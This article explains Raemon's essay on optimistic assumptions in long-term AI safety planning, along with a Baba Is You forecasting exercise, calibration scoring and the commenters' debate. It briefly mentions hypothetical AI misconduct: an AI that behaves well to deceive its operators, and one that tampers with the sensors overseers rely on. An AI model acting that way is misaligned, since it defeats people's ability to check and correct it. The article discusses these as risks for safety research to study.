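# Raemon on optimistic assumptions and "cope" in long-term and AI safety plans

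## What Raemon argues, and the complaint it started from

Raemon's *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes a mistake people make when planning for something they can attempt only once. They notice that their plan fails unless some doubtful claim is true, and then come to think the claim is probably true. "Cope" is slang for a belief held because it is comforting. Raemon watched people make this mistake while solving puzzles, and suspects that people who work on AI safety make it too.

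Raemon is the username of Raymond Arnold, who has been an organiser of LessWrong, a forum for essays about reasoning and AI risk, since 2011, according to its staff page. Lightcone Infrastructure is the forum's parent organisation. The essay appeared on LessWrong in July 2024, with a copy on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It is part of a project he calls *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, an attempt to invent better feedback loops (cycles of acting, seeing the result and correcting) for training judgement.

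AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Many people in the field expect systems far more capable than any human, and fear that one with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and does research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems first, but must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a dangerous one, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. If that is correct, part of any alignment plan has to be a one-shot plan, which is written in full before any trial and meant to work the first time.

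### Yudkowsky's complaint

The essay opens with a complaint Yudkowsky periodically makes about people whose plans for dealing with AI require an assumption they would normally doubt. When challenged, they reply that everyone is doomed if the assumption is false, so they might as well assume it is true. Raemon considers it worse when planners instead find comforting reasons to think the assumption was never doubtful, and it becomes part of a reasonable-looking worldview.

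That is worse because a planner who has stopped doubting a long shot can no longer tell a colleague or a funder what the odds are, and has no reason to prepare for failure. Some of the plans Yudkowsky has in mind are technical schemes that, in his view, avoid the hard part of alignment. Others are reckless projects that would probably make things worse.

Yudkowsky set out his reasons at length on 1 April 2022, in an essay urging readers to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought the chance of survival was close to zero, and he defined dignity as a gain in the log odds of survival. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Moving from odds of 1:1000 to 2:1000 adds as much dignity as moving from 1:2 to 1:1, even though the first change leaves survival very unlikely and the second raises its probability from 33% to 50%. The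 measure's purpose is partly psychological. It lets people find their work worthwhile without believing that it will succeed, which removes one motive for cope.

The essay's date raises some doubt about how seriously Yudkowsky meant it. Daniel Speyer quotes it in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* and advises reading it with suitable skepticism. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), the LessWrong user landfish took most of it to be serious, having heard Yudkowsky make essentially all the same points on other days of the year.

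In one passage, Yudkowsky imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act on the assumption that it will work, despite strong arguments that it won't, because everyone dies anyway if those arguments are right. Yudkowsky calls this "stepping sideways out of a mentally uncomfortable world". The reader then defends the idea more formally, using expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If all the value lies in the possible worlds where the scheme works, the reader asks, shouldn't people plan for those worlds?

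Yudkowsky's basic reply is that the worlds in which humanity survives look different. He expects the people in them to have kept an accurate picture of a bad situation, kept improving their chances, and been in a position to use a piece of luck when one arrived. Some favourable surprise might come, but the particular one that a planner's scheme needs is much less likely, and people who have arranged their work around it are badly placed to use any other. He also warns against expecting surprises to be favourable. For example, when engineers are wrong about something fundamental in rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they feared.

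He adds that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact, mostly without keeping count, and the world they are planning for becomes less probable with each one. He says the expected-utility argument could justify at most one such bet. Suppose a plan needs three independent assumptions, and a sober planner would give each a 20% chance. All three hold with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A planner who has drifted to 70% on each would put the plan's chance at 34%.

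Yudkowsky's other two replies are more practical. He thinks that in an unfamiliar and hostile domain, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work on paper has essentially no chance, and even one that looks certain to him deserves perhaps 50%. He also thinks desperate schemes tend to do active harm, because their inventors have already found a way to dismiss every objection. Both judgements come from his general view of how hard alignment is. Raemon notes that plenty of people find Yudkowsky too gloomy, and they have less reason to accept these judgements. The point about accumulating assumptions doesn't depend on his view of alignment, and also applies to a business plan.

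This argument still allows work on long shots. Landfish, who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about strategy but dislikes the slogan, distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is legitimate to work on one of them while thinking the others unlikely, as long as the researcher's estimate of the odds doesn't change during the work.

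### The slip into a more convenient world

Raemon saw that estimate shift in test sessions for a planning workshop. Participants had to write a complete plan for a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, with a probability for each step, before making a move. Three junior alignment researchers each studied a level, said it looked impossible unless some assumption held, and then rated that assumption about 70% likely. All nine such predictions were wrong.

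Raemon found it most interesting that people would say aloud both that they wouldn't normally think the assumption very likely and that the level was impossible without it, and then arrive at 70%. Raemon describes that number as low enough to leave "some plausible deniability" but high enough to make the plan look worth carrying out.

The planner's error is to treat a plan's need for an assumption as evidence that the assumption is true. That need gives the assumption no support, at least where nothing guarantees that a solution exists. The planner may correctly think "if this plan works, the assumption must be true", and then mistakenly infer that "the assumption is probably true". This is also a failure of calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the predicted things happen. Claims that a calibrated person rates at 70% come true about seven times in ten.

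In the sessions, the two forms of Yudkowsky's complaint appeared as stages of one process. Participants began with something like the open bet, reasoning that an assumption had to be true or the level couldn't be solved, and within a sentence or two they were treating that assumption as fairly safe.

### Working where progress feels easy

A person can also go wrong without overrating any assumption, by working on whatever they can make headway on, even if it doesn't bring them closer to their goal. Raemon calls this finding traction in the wrong direction, and takes the examples from solo practice with games and puzzles.

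In *Baba Is You*, some parts of a level are easy to push around, and moving them opens up new options that often have nothing to do with winning. A player who starts from those parts is forward chaining, or planning from the moves now available. Raemon often finds it faster to backchain, which means starting from the goal and working backwards to the steps it requires. In the discussion under the essay, Raemon suggested a link with the workshop sessions, where participants seemed mostly to have been forward chaining in their heads and made their doubtful assumptions once they got stuck.

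In other games, steady improvement works for a while and then stops working. A player makes choices that add 10 units of production or damage, which is real progress at that stage, then reaches the next stage and discovers that survival required 100. Doing more of the same would not have closed the gap, because finding 100 extra units takes quite different thinking from finding 10. Raemon regrets that nobody asked in time whether the game would ever become much harder all at once, and whether the current tinkering was any preparation for that. Raemon believes AI poses the same kind of problem.

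The last example comes from *Thinking Physics*, a book of conceptual physics problems, and involves no misleading game board. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality* uses the problems to practice mapping out one's own confusions over a couple of hours. On a first attempt, Raemon brainstormed several approaches, tried each, looked for missing considerations, and built models and estimates. This felt productive and reasonable, but the answer was wrong. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right. Raemon had done most of what a careful person is supposed to do, but the feeling of making progress did not show whether the method suited the problem.

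Yudkowsky makes a similar charge in *AGI Ruin*, writing that almost everyone in the AI safety field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish. He blames incentives, because a researcher who can get funding for tractable work has little reason to try something harder and probably fail. Raemon's examples suggest that career incentives are not the only cause. Nobody was paying for the physics problem, and the pull towards comfortable work was still there, so better funding rules would not remove it.

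### From puzzles to research

Raemon says that an artificial puzzle is easier than a long-term research project in several ways. Its designer has made sure it has a solution, it confines the player to a small world, it makes fairly clear what sort of question to ask, and it shows unmistakably at the end whether the answer was right. But designers also try to make puzzles more counterintuitive than reality is on average, so it isn't entirely fair to blame a player who falls for a red herring. Raemon still judges puzzles to be mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems, so people who go astray in the puzzle should expect to do no better in research.

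Raemon next considers whether forecasting skill carries over from one setting to another. Raemon became good at a calibration game from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, within a couple of hours, but the skill did not carry over well to forecasts about things Raemon cared about. Neither had decades of informal prediction in daily life. Forming hypotheses about a puzzle is probably harder than the calibration game and easier than making a long-term research plan. A research plan is also hard to put in a form that anyone could bet on, and Raemon suspects that most researchers never try. Raemon presents all this as personal experience plus a guess about others, and doesn't know whether the three junior researchers had any calibration training.

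Research taste is a trained sense of which research directions will be fruitful. Raemon accepts that people acquire a decent version of it in their own field, through trial and error and from mentors, but doubts that it is very reliable without deliberate calibration practice or that it transfers well to other fields. The stock example is the brilliant physicist who assumes that the simplifications used in physics will work equally well in another subject.

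Alignment has a more basic difficulty. Trial and error improves researchers' taste only if they learn which attempts failed, and no one has yet seen which research helps to keep a superintelligent system safe. Some people have produced real results, in experiments on current models or in theory such as logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. But Raemon argues that there is no direct evidence that this kind of productivity will matter for superintelligent AI agents. On what good taste consists of in existential safety research, which aims to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, Raemon writes, "I think we are guessing." That conclusion rests on the lack of observed outcomes, so it would stand even if every workshop participant had solved the puzzle.

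Raemon then tells three groups of people that they should be scared, and addresses each separately because their feedback is inadequate in different ways. Theorists who work directly on the hardest parts of alignment have weak feedback loops or none, so they can hold a wrong idea for years without encountering evidence against it.

Researchers who experiment on current machine learning systems have plenty of feedback, which Raemon calls tempting. It is unclear whether or how the lessons apply to superintelligent agents. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he expects many alignment problems not to appear naturally until systems are already dangerous. His leading example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its operators, a problem that a long run of good results on weaker systems would not reveal. Raemon adds that many of these feedback loops also make AI more capable, so a researcher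 who follows them may feel productive while bringing the danger closer.

People in AI policy research and advocacy can partly see some levers of power, but it is unclear how the levers fit together or whether pulling them helps long-term safety. A policy worker can win a campaign and still not know whether the win helped.

Addressing the groups separately also makes it harder for either to assume the warning is meant for the other. Experimenters could easily take a general complaint about weak feedback to be about theorists, and theorists could take a complaint about easy progress to be about experimenters.

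Raemon concedes that "be scared" is not very useful advice and has no great prescription to replace it. The habits the essay recommends are a best guess. One is to make cruxy predictions, which are checkable forecasts whose outcome would change what the planner does.

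## Running the puzzle exercise and scoring the predictions

The puzzle exercise lets people practise making predictions about a plan and learn within a couple of hours whether they were right. Raemon's warning is based on nine failed predictions from this exercise. What we can conclude from them depends on the players' task and the levels they played.

*Baba Is You* is a 2019 puzzle game by the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari. Each level fits on one screen, and its rules are written in word blocks that the player can push around. When the blocks BABA, IS and YOU are lined up, the player controls a small white creature called Baba. WALL IS STOP makes walls block the way, and pushing one of those words out of line lets Baba walk through them. ROCK IS FLAG turns every rock into a flag. To win, the player usually has to move an object with the property YOU onto one with the property WIN.

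*Baba Is You* suits the exercise because it falls between Sudoku and Mastermind. A Sudoku player has all the information at the start and can check a solution by reasoning alone, so little comes as a surprise. In Mastermind the important information is hidden, so players can't plan far ahead without guessing and seeing the results. *Baba Is You* is closer to Sudoku because players can see the whole level and plan in detail, but a level may contain a word whose effect they have never seen. Many levels also have apparent solutions that turn out to be dead ends.

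### The procedure

Raemon published the instructions as *Exercise* after tests on about six people, including Raemon. The instructions allow two to three hours, and players spend most of that time looking at a static board.

1. The player chooses a level they have not played, preferably one with at least one unfamiliar rule or object.
2. Without touching the controls, they study the board and write down everything that seems relevant, including their own thoughts as they occur. They guess how each unfamiliar element will behave. Two or three guesses per element are enough.
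3. They write a complete plan as a series of steps. Where a step could go two ways, they say what they will do in each case. The plan needs the most likely branch and perhaps one or two backups, because mapping every possibility would take far too long.
4. They write down how likely each step is to go as expected, and list what else might happen. If one of the alternatives now looks likelier than the planned outcome, they revise the plan.
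5. They state an overall probability that the plan will work.
6. They carry out the plan and note any surprises, distinguishing those at steps they had marked as doubtful from those they had not seen coming at all.
7. If the plan fails, they go back and write another. After three earnest attempts they may play the level however they like.
8. Whether or not they solved it, they spend ten minutes on a debrief. The prompts include how they could have reached the key idea faster, and whether the thinking that worked would help with other problems.

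A player who has no idea what to do should stop planning, set a ten-minute timer and try to list ten strategies for approaching the puzzle. Examples include splitting it into subgoals, having a snack or writing down as many dumb ideas as possible. Raemon recommends spending another ten minutes listing strategies after each failed attempt.

In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, describes a useful addition to the exercise that directly guards against cope. At one point only one solution seemed possible, but the game showed that it was wrong, and the right answer came immediately afterwards. The research lead therefore suggests pretending that the favourite solution is impossible before testing it, and asking what the next guess would be.

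If a plan's necessary steps or assumptions are independent, the overall probability in step 5 of the exercise is the product of their probabilities. Five such steps at 90% each give the plan a 59% chance. Even when the steps aren't independent, a plan is never more likely to succeed than its least likely necessary step, so a player who rates a crucial assumption at 70% should put the whole plan at 70% or lower.

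At a later multi-day workshop, Raemon had people make two further predictions, which *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* lists among those relevant to most plans. They estimated the chance of being "surprised in a surprising-way", by something they had not even considered, and the chance of making a basic mistake while carrying out a sound plan. Recording the two separately helps a player work out afterwards why a plan failed.

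Players can also record how well they think they understand the level. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon observes that people without a clear understanding tend to talk themselves into sketchy premises, while the true solution often feels "crisp and clear and inevitable". Some of that feeling could come from hindsight, so it helps to write down a numerical rating, or a sentence about any remaining doubts, before learning whether the solution works.

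### The sessions Raemon reported

The nine misses came from one-to-one sessions that Raemon ran with three junior researchers. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels without much difficulty before reaching a harder one. The third had played a little before and started near their previous stopping point. Each researcher made three attempts at the hard level, with a different doubtful assumption each time. All the forecasts were about 70% except one from the third researcher, who admitted to having been wrong last time and went down to 60%.

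Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of "young smart people" and got similar results, with participants giving forecasts such as 90% and then failing. Raemon doesn't report how many people took part or how many predictions they made.

Raemon thinks a later group, which mixed younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of them pessimistic, did better overall. One wrote a correct plan on the first try. Another's plan failed, but they had given it a suitably low chance of working. A third, whom Raemon calls Bob, made three unsuccessful attempts and gave each about a 50% chance. Bob had expected the task to be hard but doable, with some surprises, but the errors were of kinds Bob had not thought of. Bob left unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all, and alarmed at how confidently other people talked about events several steps ahead.

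### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

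A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. A calibrated person who always says 70% would average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The three researchers averaged 0.48, counting the 60% forecast, so they would have scored much better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score measures how bad the forecasts were, but not how likely a calibrated person would be to have the same run of misses by chance. The table gives that probability for runs of three and nine misses, assuming the forecasts are independent.

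| Stated probability | Brier score of each miss | Chance of three misses in a row | Chance of nine misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 2.7% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 12.5% | about 1 in 500 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 34% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 73% | 39% |

The chance that nine forecasts made at 70% would all miss is 0.3<sup>9</sup>, or about 1 in 50,000. One of the nine was actually made at 60%, which raises the chance to about 1 in 38,000. Forecasts near 10% would have fitted the results far better. An experienced player of the game independently reports that when a level looks provably impossible and they start trying unlikely ideas just in case, fewer than one in ten work.

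A calibrated forecaster who made three predictions at 50% would miss all three one time in eight, so Bob's three misses alone are weak evidence of miscalibration. Bob was shaken by the kind of error, which a forecast of success or failure doesn't capture. The separate prediction about unconsidered surprises would have captured it.

The figure of 1 in 50,000 overstates the evidence because the nine predictions were not independent. Each researcher made three of them about the same level, and one mistaken belief about how a block works can ruin three plans in a row. The Timaeus research lead similarly noticed the same blind spot in three different levels, a tendency to rule out options too early when sure of how the world works. If each researcher counts only once, the chance rises to 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%.

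That correction probably goes too far. The researchers made their second and third forecasts after seeing a plan fail, so they knew they had misunderstood something about the level. If one miss makes another more likely, they had reason to lower their next forecast a good deal, but they hardly changed it.

The count also leaves out the two newcomers' successes on the first couple of levels, which they had planned their way through by the same method. Raemon forgot these successes when first writing the essay and conceded that they weaken its rhetorical force, though those levels are much easier and exist mainly to teach the rules. The three-attempt rule also skews the count toward misses, since a player who succeeds at once adds one hit and a player who is stuck adds three misses.

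The sample is also tiny, and the levels were not standardised. Raemon does not name the levels or give the probabilities for the other steps of the plans. There was no control group of people who rated the same assumptions without having a plan that depended on them. If such a group had also said 70%, the cause would look more like ordinary overconfidence about a hard puzzle. The evidence that the plan itself raised the number is that the researchers said aloud that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely.

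### Other people's results

People who tried the exercise elsewhere did better. A rationality meetup in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, ran it in spring 2025. The announcement, *baba is planmaking*, invited people to share computers in twos or threes, since they would spend little of the evening playing. The group used pen and paper and did two rounds, with half an hour of ordinary play in between.

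One attendee, who had played a few times years earlier, solved both recommended levels with the first plan they carried out. They had already discarded many other plans, some because they had gaps and some because they depended on a guess the attendee thought was only about 10% likely to be right. The three researchers had the same kind of doubtful assumption available, but this attendee rated it as unlikely and so kept looking for another plan. They also found that when they had a beginning and an end but no way to connect them, it was better to drop the whole approach than to keep working on the middle.

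Another attendee was still stuck on the first level after two rounds of brainstorming strategies, then solved the second level with a partner. Someone who is stuck has no prediction to score, but that is a better result than a confident plan based on a guess.

A player who had finished only the game's first world tried three levels alone, aiming for about 90% confidence before making a move. The first two took 45 and 40 minutes, plus 20 minutes of reflection each. On both, the player's initial idea would have failed, but they knew to keep going and found a correct solution. On the third level, which was easy, the player found five candidate solutions and rated them 65% to 90% likely to work. All five worked.

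If anything, those five forecasts suggest underconfidence, but they don't cancel out the nine misses. A calibrated forecaster would get five out of five between 12% and 59% of the time, depending on how confident the forecasts were. All five also concerned one easy level, so understanding it correctly could make them all succeed, just as one misunderstanding could make three plans fail on a hard level. These players also chose to write up their experiences, and people who did badly may have been less inclined to. Still, their reports show that people can do the exercise without being overconfident.

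### Choosing a level

The choice of level probably explains some of the difference between these results. Raemon originally had newcomers start at the beginning of the game and experienced players continue from where they had stopped. Neither worked well. The opening levels were too easy because they are tutorials that practically force the player to learn the rules, while people who stop playing often do so at a level they couldn't solve. One workshop participant chose such a level, struggled with it for two hours, then looked up the answer and decided they could never have worked it out. They were the only person at that workshop who didn't rate the exercise highly.

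The three junior researchers chose their levels this old way. The third researcher started near where they had left off, so that level may have been unusually hard for them. That wouldn't justify a forecast of 70%, because judging the difficulty is part of the task, but it makes the failures less surprising.

A level can also be too familiar. kaleb, a mathematician who took Raemon's role at the Kitchener-Waterloo meetup, had played the game about five years earlier and still remembered how everything in the first level worked. kaleb was therefore very sure of each step, and nothing came as a surprise. Writing out the whole solution in advance still seemed worthwhile, but more as practice in planning than in forecasting.

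Raemon has since built a new opening puzzle (level code K9RG-G8K2) for people who have never played, and revised it after a couple of playtests. Newcomers should avoid reading about the game first, because working out the basic rules from the board is part of the challenge. For people with some experience, Raemon recommends two existing levels, "Tiny Pond" (44YI-7VH7) and "The River" (98x8-I1IC), which the meetup used. Anyone who has played both has to find another level that seems hard but not too hard.

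A later worksheet makes the procedure stricter. Before planning, the player spends ten minutes observing the level, writing at least two hypotheses for each uncertainty and giving each hypothesis a probability. The player then aims for a plan they are 95% sure of, although an honest lower number is better than an inflated one. After a failed run, the player writes down whether they understand why the surprise happened and whether any clue could have revealed it in advance. The levels are also available in a free browser version.

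The worksheet also treats experiments as expensive, with each move costing an imaginary $5,000 and taking a week of research time. Players aim to solve the level in one go or with as few experiments as possible. This partly answers a complaint that many people at the meetup made to kaleb, that the exercise felt artificial because a researcher would always try things out first. kaleb suggested telling players more clearly that some problems make early experiments prohibitively expensive, or letting them plan and run two or three small experiments before returning to the long-term plan.

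## Judging what the puzzle results show about AI safety plans

Players of *Baba Is You* know that every level has a solution. Researchers have no such assurance about AI alignment, and several people who commented on Raemon's essay thought the difference made the failed predictions more reasonable than they look. One commenter set out the players' reasoning as a syllogism:

1. There is a solution.
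2. If X is false, there is no solution.
3. Therefore X is true.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. In the game, players can safely assume the first premise, but they were wrong about the second because they had searched the level much less thoroughly than they thought.

In AI safety the first premise is doubtful too, since nobody knows whether a workable solution exists with the resources available. A researcher who reasoned this way about AI could be wrong both that a solution exists and about how well they understand the situation. Raemon's sessions could show only the second mistake, because the puzzles did have solutions, and players who assumed so might not assume it elsewhere. From watching discussions of AI risk, the commenter did think that many people in them assume a solution exists for emotional reasons. Another commenter replied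 that the players' mistake is worrying enough, because overestimating how well you understand a situation would do just as much damage in alignment.

### How much a guaranteed solution supports an assumption

A guarantee that the level is solvable does give X some support, and a made-up example shows how much. Suppose a player would normally give X a probability of *x*, and the level is certainly solvable if X is true. Let *m* be the probability that the level has some other solution the player has overlooked, whether or not X is true. Then

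P(level is solvable) = *x* + (1 − *x*)*m*

P(X, given that the level is solvable) = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)*m*)

For a player who starts with X at 10%, the answer depends heavily on *m*:

| Chance of an overlooked solution (*m*) | Probability of X, given that the level is solvable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 69% |

A player who goes from 10% to 70% is therefore claiming to be about 95% sure that they missed nothing. In all nine failed predictions in Raemon's sessions, the player had missed something.

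One experienced player describes being stuck on the game's final level with a detailed plan that solved everything except one obstacle in the middle, and spending hours on that obstacle. The eventual solution dealt with several of the level's other problems in entirely different ways and never got past the obstacle.

For a real problem with no guaranteed solution, X stays at 10%. With *x* at 10% and *m* at 50%, the problem has a 55% chance of being solvable. In an intermediate case, where independent evidence raised this to 80% without favouring any particular route, X would rise to about 15%, so general optimism about alignment can't make an unlikely assumption safe to rely on.

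A commenter suggested building new levels, some of them unsolvable, and letting players write either a solution or a proof that none exists, and expected even fewer correct answers. Such a test would also help with the objection about the first premise. If players knew that half the levels were impossible and still rated their doubtful assumptions at 70%, the guarantee of a solution could not explain their confidence.

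### Believing an assumption and acting on it

One commenter's main lesson from the sessions was that players should have separated how useful an assumption would be if true from how likely it was to be true. In the example above, a player who gives X an 18% probability can reasonably try the plan if there is no penalty for failing. If there is only one attempt, the player should keep looking, because there is an 82% chance that the solution is one they haven't found yet.

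The same goes for funding research, where low odds for each project are a reason to support more of them. Suppose a funder can support several independent projects, each with a 10% chance of solving a problem. Ten projects give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A funder who believes each project has a 70% chance may stop at two, expecting a 91% chance of success when the real chance is 19%.

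### Wishful thinking or an incomplete search

The players' mistake may not have been "cope", which implies that they believed the assumption because they wanted their plan to work. One commenter did blame motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what feels good. But players could have arrived at 70% just by giving too little weight to possibilities they had not thought of.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein measured that kind of neglect in *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of their 1978 study. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. According to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA handbook, the study tested experienced mechanics with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches included battery trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start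 and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

A second group of mechanics saw the tree with three branches missing. They should have added all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they added only half. People who weren't mechanics neglected the missing causes much more.

None of these people had a plan that depended on the answer, so the neglect doesn't require a motive. Later studies call this neglect pruning bias. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for it: availability (how easily causes come to mind), the ambiguity of the categories and the credibility of the tree. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

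Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose another mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, estimates changed with how the possibilities were divided, even among top experts in decision analysis. On this account, a puzzle player choosing between "X" and "something else" would start at 50%, only 20 points below 70%. If this is the cause, dividing "something else" into several specific possibilities should lower the estimate for X.

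Neglect as mild as the mechanics' would probably not be enough by itself. In the earlier example, a player who gave overlooked solutions half the weight they deserved would use an *m* of 25% instead of 50%, and put X at 31%. To reach 70%, the player would have to give them about a tenth of the weight they deserved. But the players were inexperienced and the level was hard, so they may well have neglected more than the mechanics did.

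The sessions had no control group, so they can't separate the two causes, and what the players said aloud fits both. Someone who calls an assumption unlikely but necessary may want to win or may have run out of ideas. The difference matters less to a person judging someone else's plan, because the estimate is too high even if the planner is sincere.

### Do the results also count against predictions of doom?

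One commenter thought that if the essay's anecdotes show that planning is hard and people should distrust alignment plans, they show just as well that abstract reasoning about unfamiliar subjects is hard and people should distrust arguments that AI will kill everyone.

A commenter whom Raemon calls Eli replied that the players repeatedly made overly optimistic assumptions because those assumptions supported a plan, which is a more specific problem than bad reasoning. If people tend to do this, Eli argued, we should demand much stronger evidence that a plan will work, not just become more uncertain about everything.

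Another reply compared alignment to cryptography, where the standard advice is not to design your own encryption system. So many people have confidently designed one and missed serious flaws that it is sensible to expect a new system to fail. An alignment plan may similarly have many parts that all have to work, with an intelligent opponent looking for the weak one. If a plan has ten parts, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 2.8%, so uncertainty about the parts makes the whole plan look worse.

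That calculation is sensitive to its inputs. A plan that needs ten parts to work, each with a 95% chance, has a 60% chance of success. Plans with backups can also be more likely to succeed than their individual parts. Three independent safeguards that each work 30% of the time give a 66% chance that at least one works. The number of parts also depends partly on how the plan is described. In an older LessWrong discussion of the fault-tree study, about the prospects for reviving frozen bodies, a commenter pointed out that some people won't give any step more than a 99% chance. If a process is divided into 100 steps, their estimates will imply less than a 37% chance of success, however reliable the steps really are.

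A third commenter defended the comparison with puzzles by distinguishing prisons from bridges. A bridge only has to withstand the forces of nature, while a prison has to hold people who are trying to get out. A puzzle whose designer has hidden the solution is more like a prison, and the commenter expected first plans to succeed far more often in a game about building bridges. This supports Raemon's argument only if alignment is also like building a prison. People who think AI systems can be trained not to work against their operators would reject the comparison, and the puzzle results can't show whether they are right.

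When someone pointed out that the objection also undermines arguments that AI will turn out well by default, the objector agreed, saying that all these arguments can point in many directions depending on a person's background beliefs. The objector thought it was reasonable to come away from the sessions distrusting arguments for doom, and saw a sign of confirmation bias in the fact that the essay didn't mention this conclusion.

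Raemon admitted to some bias. When the players failed, Raemon first thought that this looked like what Yudkowsky was complaining about. Raemon realised only later that the results should also make people pessimistic about attempts to bypass current machine learning and solve the hard problem correctly the first time, which is closer to the work Yudkowsky favours. Raemon added that point to the essay, but wasn't sure that leaving out arguments for doom was a further sign of bias, since the sessions were mostly about making plans. Raemon put the chance of doom at "somewhere between 10% and 90%".

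The objector could have made more of the syllogism, because "This level is impossible unless X is true" is a pessimistic claim. The players reached it by abstract reasoning about something unfamiliar, and they were wrong every time. Someone who says that no current approach to alignment can possibly work is making a similar claim. The game is only limited evidence against such claims, though, because its designer made sure that every claim of impossibility would be false. In the reply to the objector, Eli explains why a plan that needs a doubtful assumption deserves extra suspicion, but gives no reason to exempt predictions of disaster from ordinary suspicion.

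### The demand for a plan that works first time

Other commenters rejected the exercise's central rule. One wrote that almost all plans fail on the first try, even good plans by capable people, so a problem that truly requires a complete plan and allows no second attempt is probably impossible. The commenter advised anyone who seems to face such a problem to stop, rest a little and check whether the constraint is real. Another replied that Yudkowsky would agree about taking an easier route but would deny that one always exists. The first commenter said this missed the point, because a person in that position needs to do something else even if there is no easier route.

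People working on real problems can often change the task. One commenter gave the examples of replacing a ship's sails with diesel engines and solving an integral numerically. A *Baba Is You* player who has to finish the level has much less freedom to do this.

One commenter made the related complaint that demanding a complete plan encourages perfectionism and leads people to discard useful ideas too early. The commenter cited Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who had argued in an earlier discussion that it is very hard to reason correctly about a subject without experiments. Pope thought the alignment community dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. For example, nobody had clearly explained to Pope why rewarding an AI for making people smile was certain to fail, rather than just a terrible idea that would probably fail.

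John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had argued in the same discussion that a new field always contains surprises, so a plan that any surprise could ruin is certain to fail. Wentworth thought people often misunderstood this kind of criticism. When a critic describes one way a plan could go wrong, its author may reply that this failure is unlikely, but the critic usually means it as one example of a whole class of failures to which the plan is vulnerable.

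Pope and Wentworth can both be right about a given idea, since it may be too fragile to rely on and still be worth an experiment. Their disagreement matters most when the experiment is dangerous, as Yudkowsky expects the first full test of an alignment plan to be. One commenter thought it "partly but not 100% true" that superintelligent AI would allow no second try. Results from tests on weak systems may hold for stronger ones in some respects but not others, and careful study of how the systems differ could show in advance which results to trust.

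In the discussion, Raemon described a long-running debate between two camps. One says that we get only one critical try and that most alignment research avoids the hard part. The other says that nobody solves remote, complex problems on the first try, so researchers have to break alignment into pieces they can test. Raemon started out mostly in the first camp but came to think that both concerns might be "hair on fire" important, and was frustrated with people on each side who ignored the other side's concern.

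One response is to build tests that resemble the final problem as closely as possible, and to keep improving both the tests and the solutions. Raemon mentioned "model organisms of misalignment", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. Such tests give researchers more chances to learn before the dangerous attempt, but someone still has to judge how well the tests represent it.

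### How others used the argument

In December 2024, Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* used the sessions to support a much broader criticism. It compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones humanity's survival depends on, and tries to explain why.

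Part of the explanation is selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob picks an easy one and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, even if nobody has deceived themselves.

The rest of the explanation is psychological. A third researcher, Carol, is working on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She realises that the AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and flinches back to easier questions. She finds a justification only afterwards. In one version, she adds a simplifying assumption and says that the problem would be impossible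 without it. Wentworth writes that Raemon's workshop "apparently reproduced this phenomenon very reliably".

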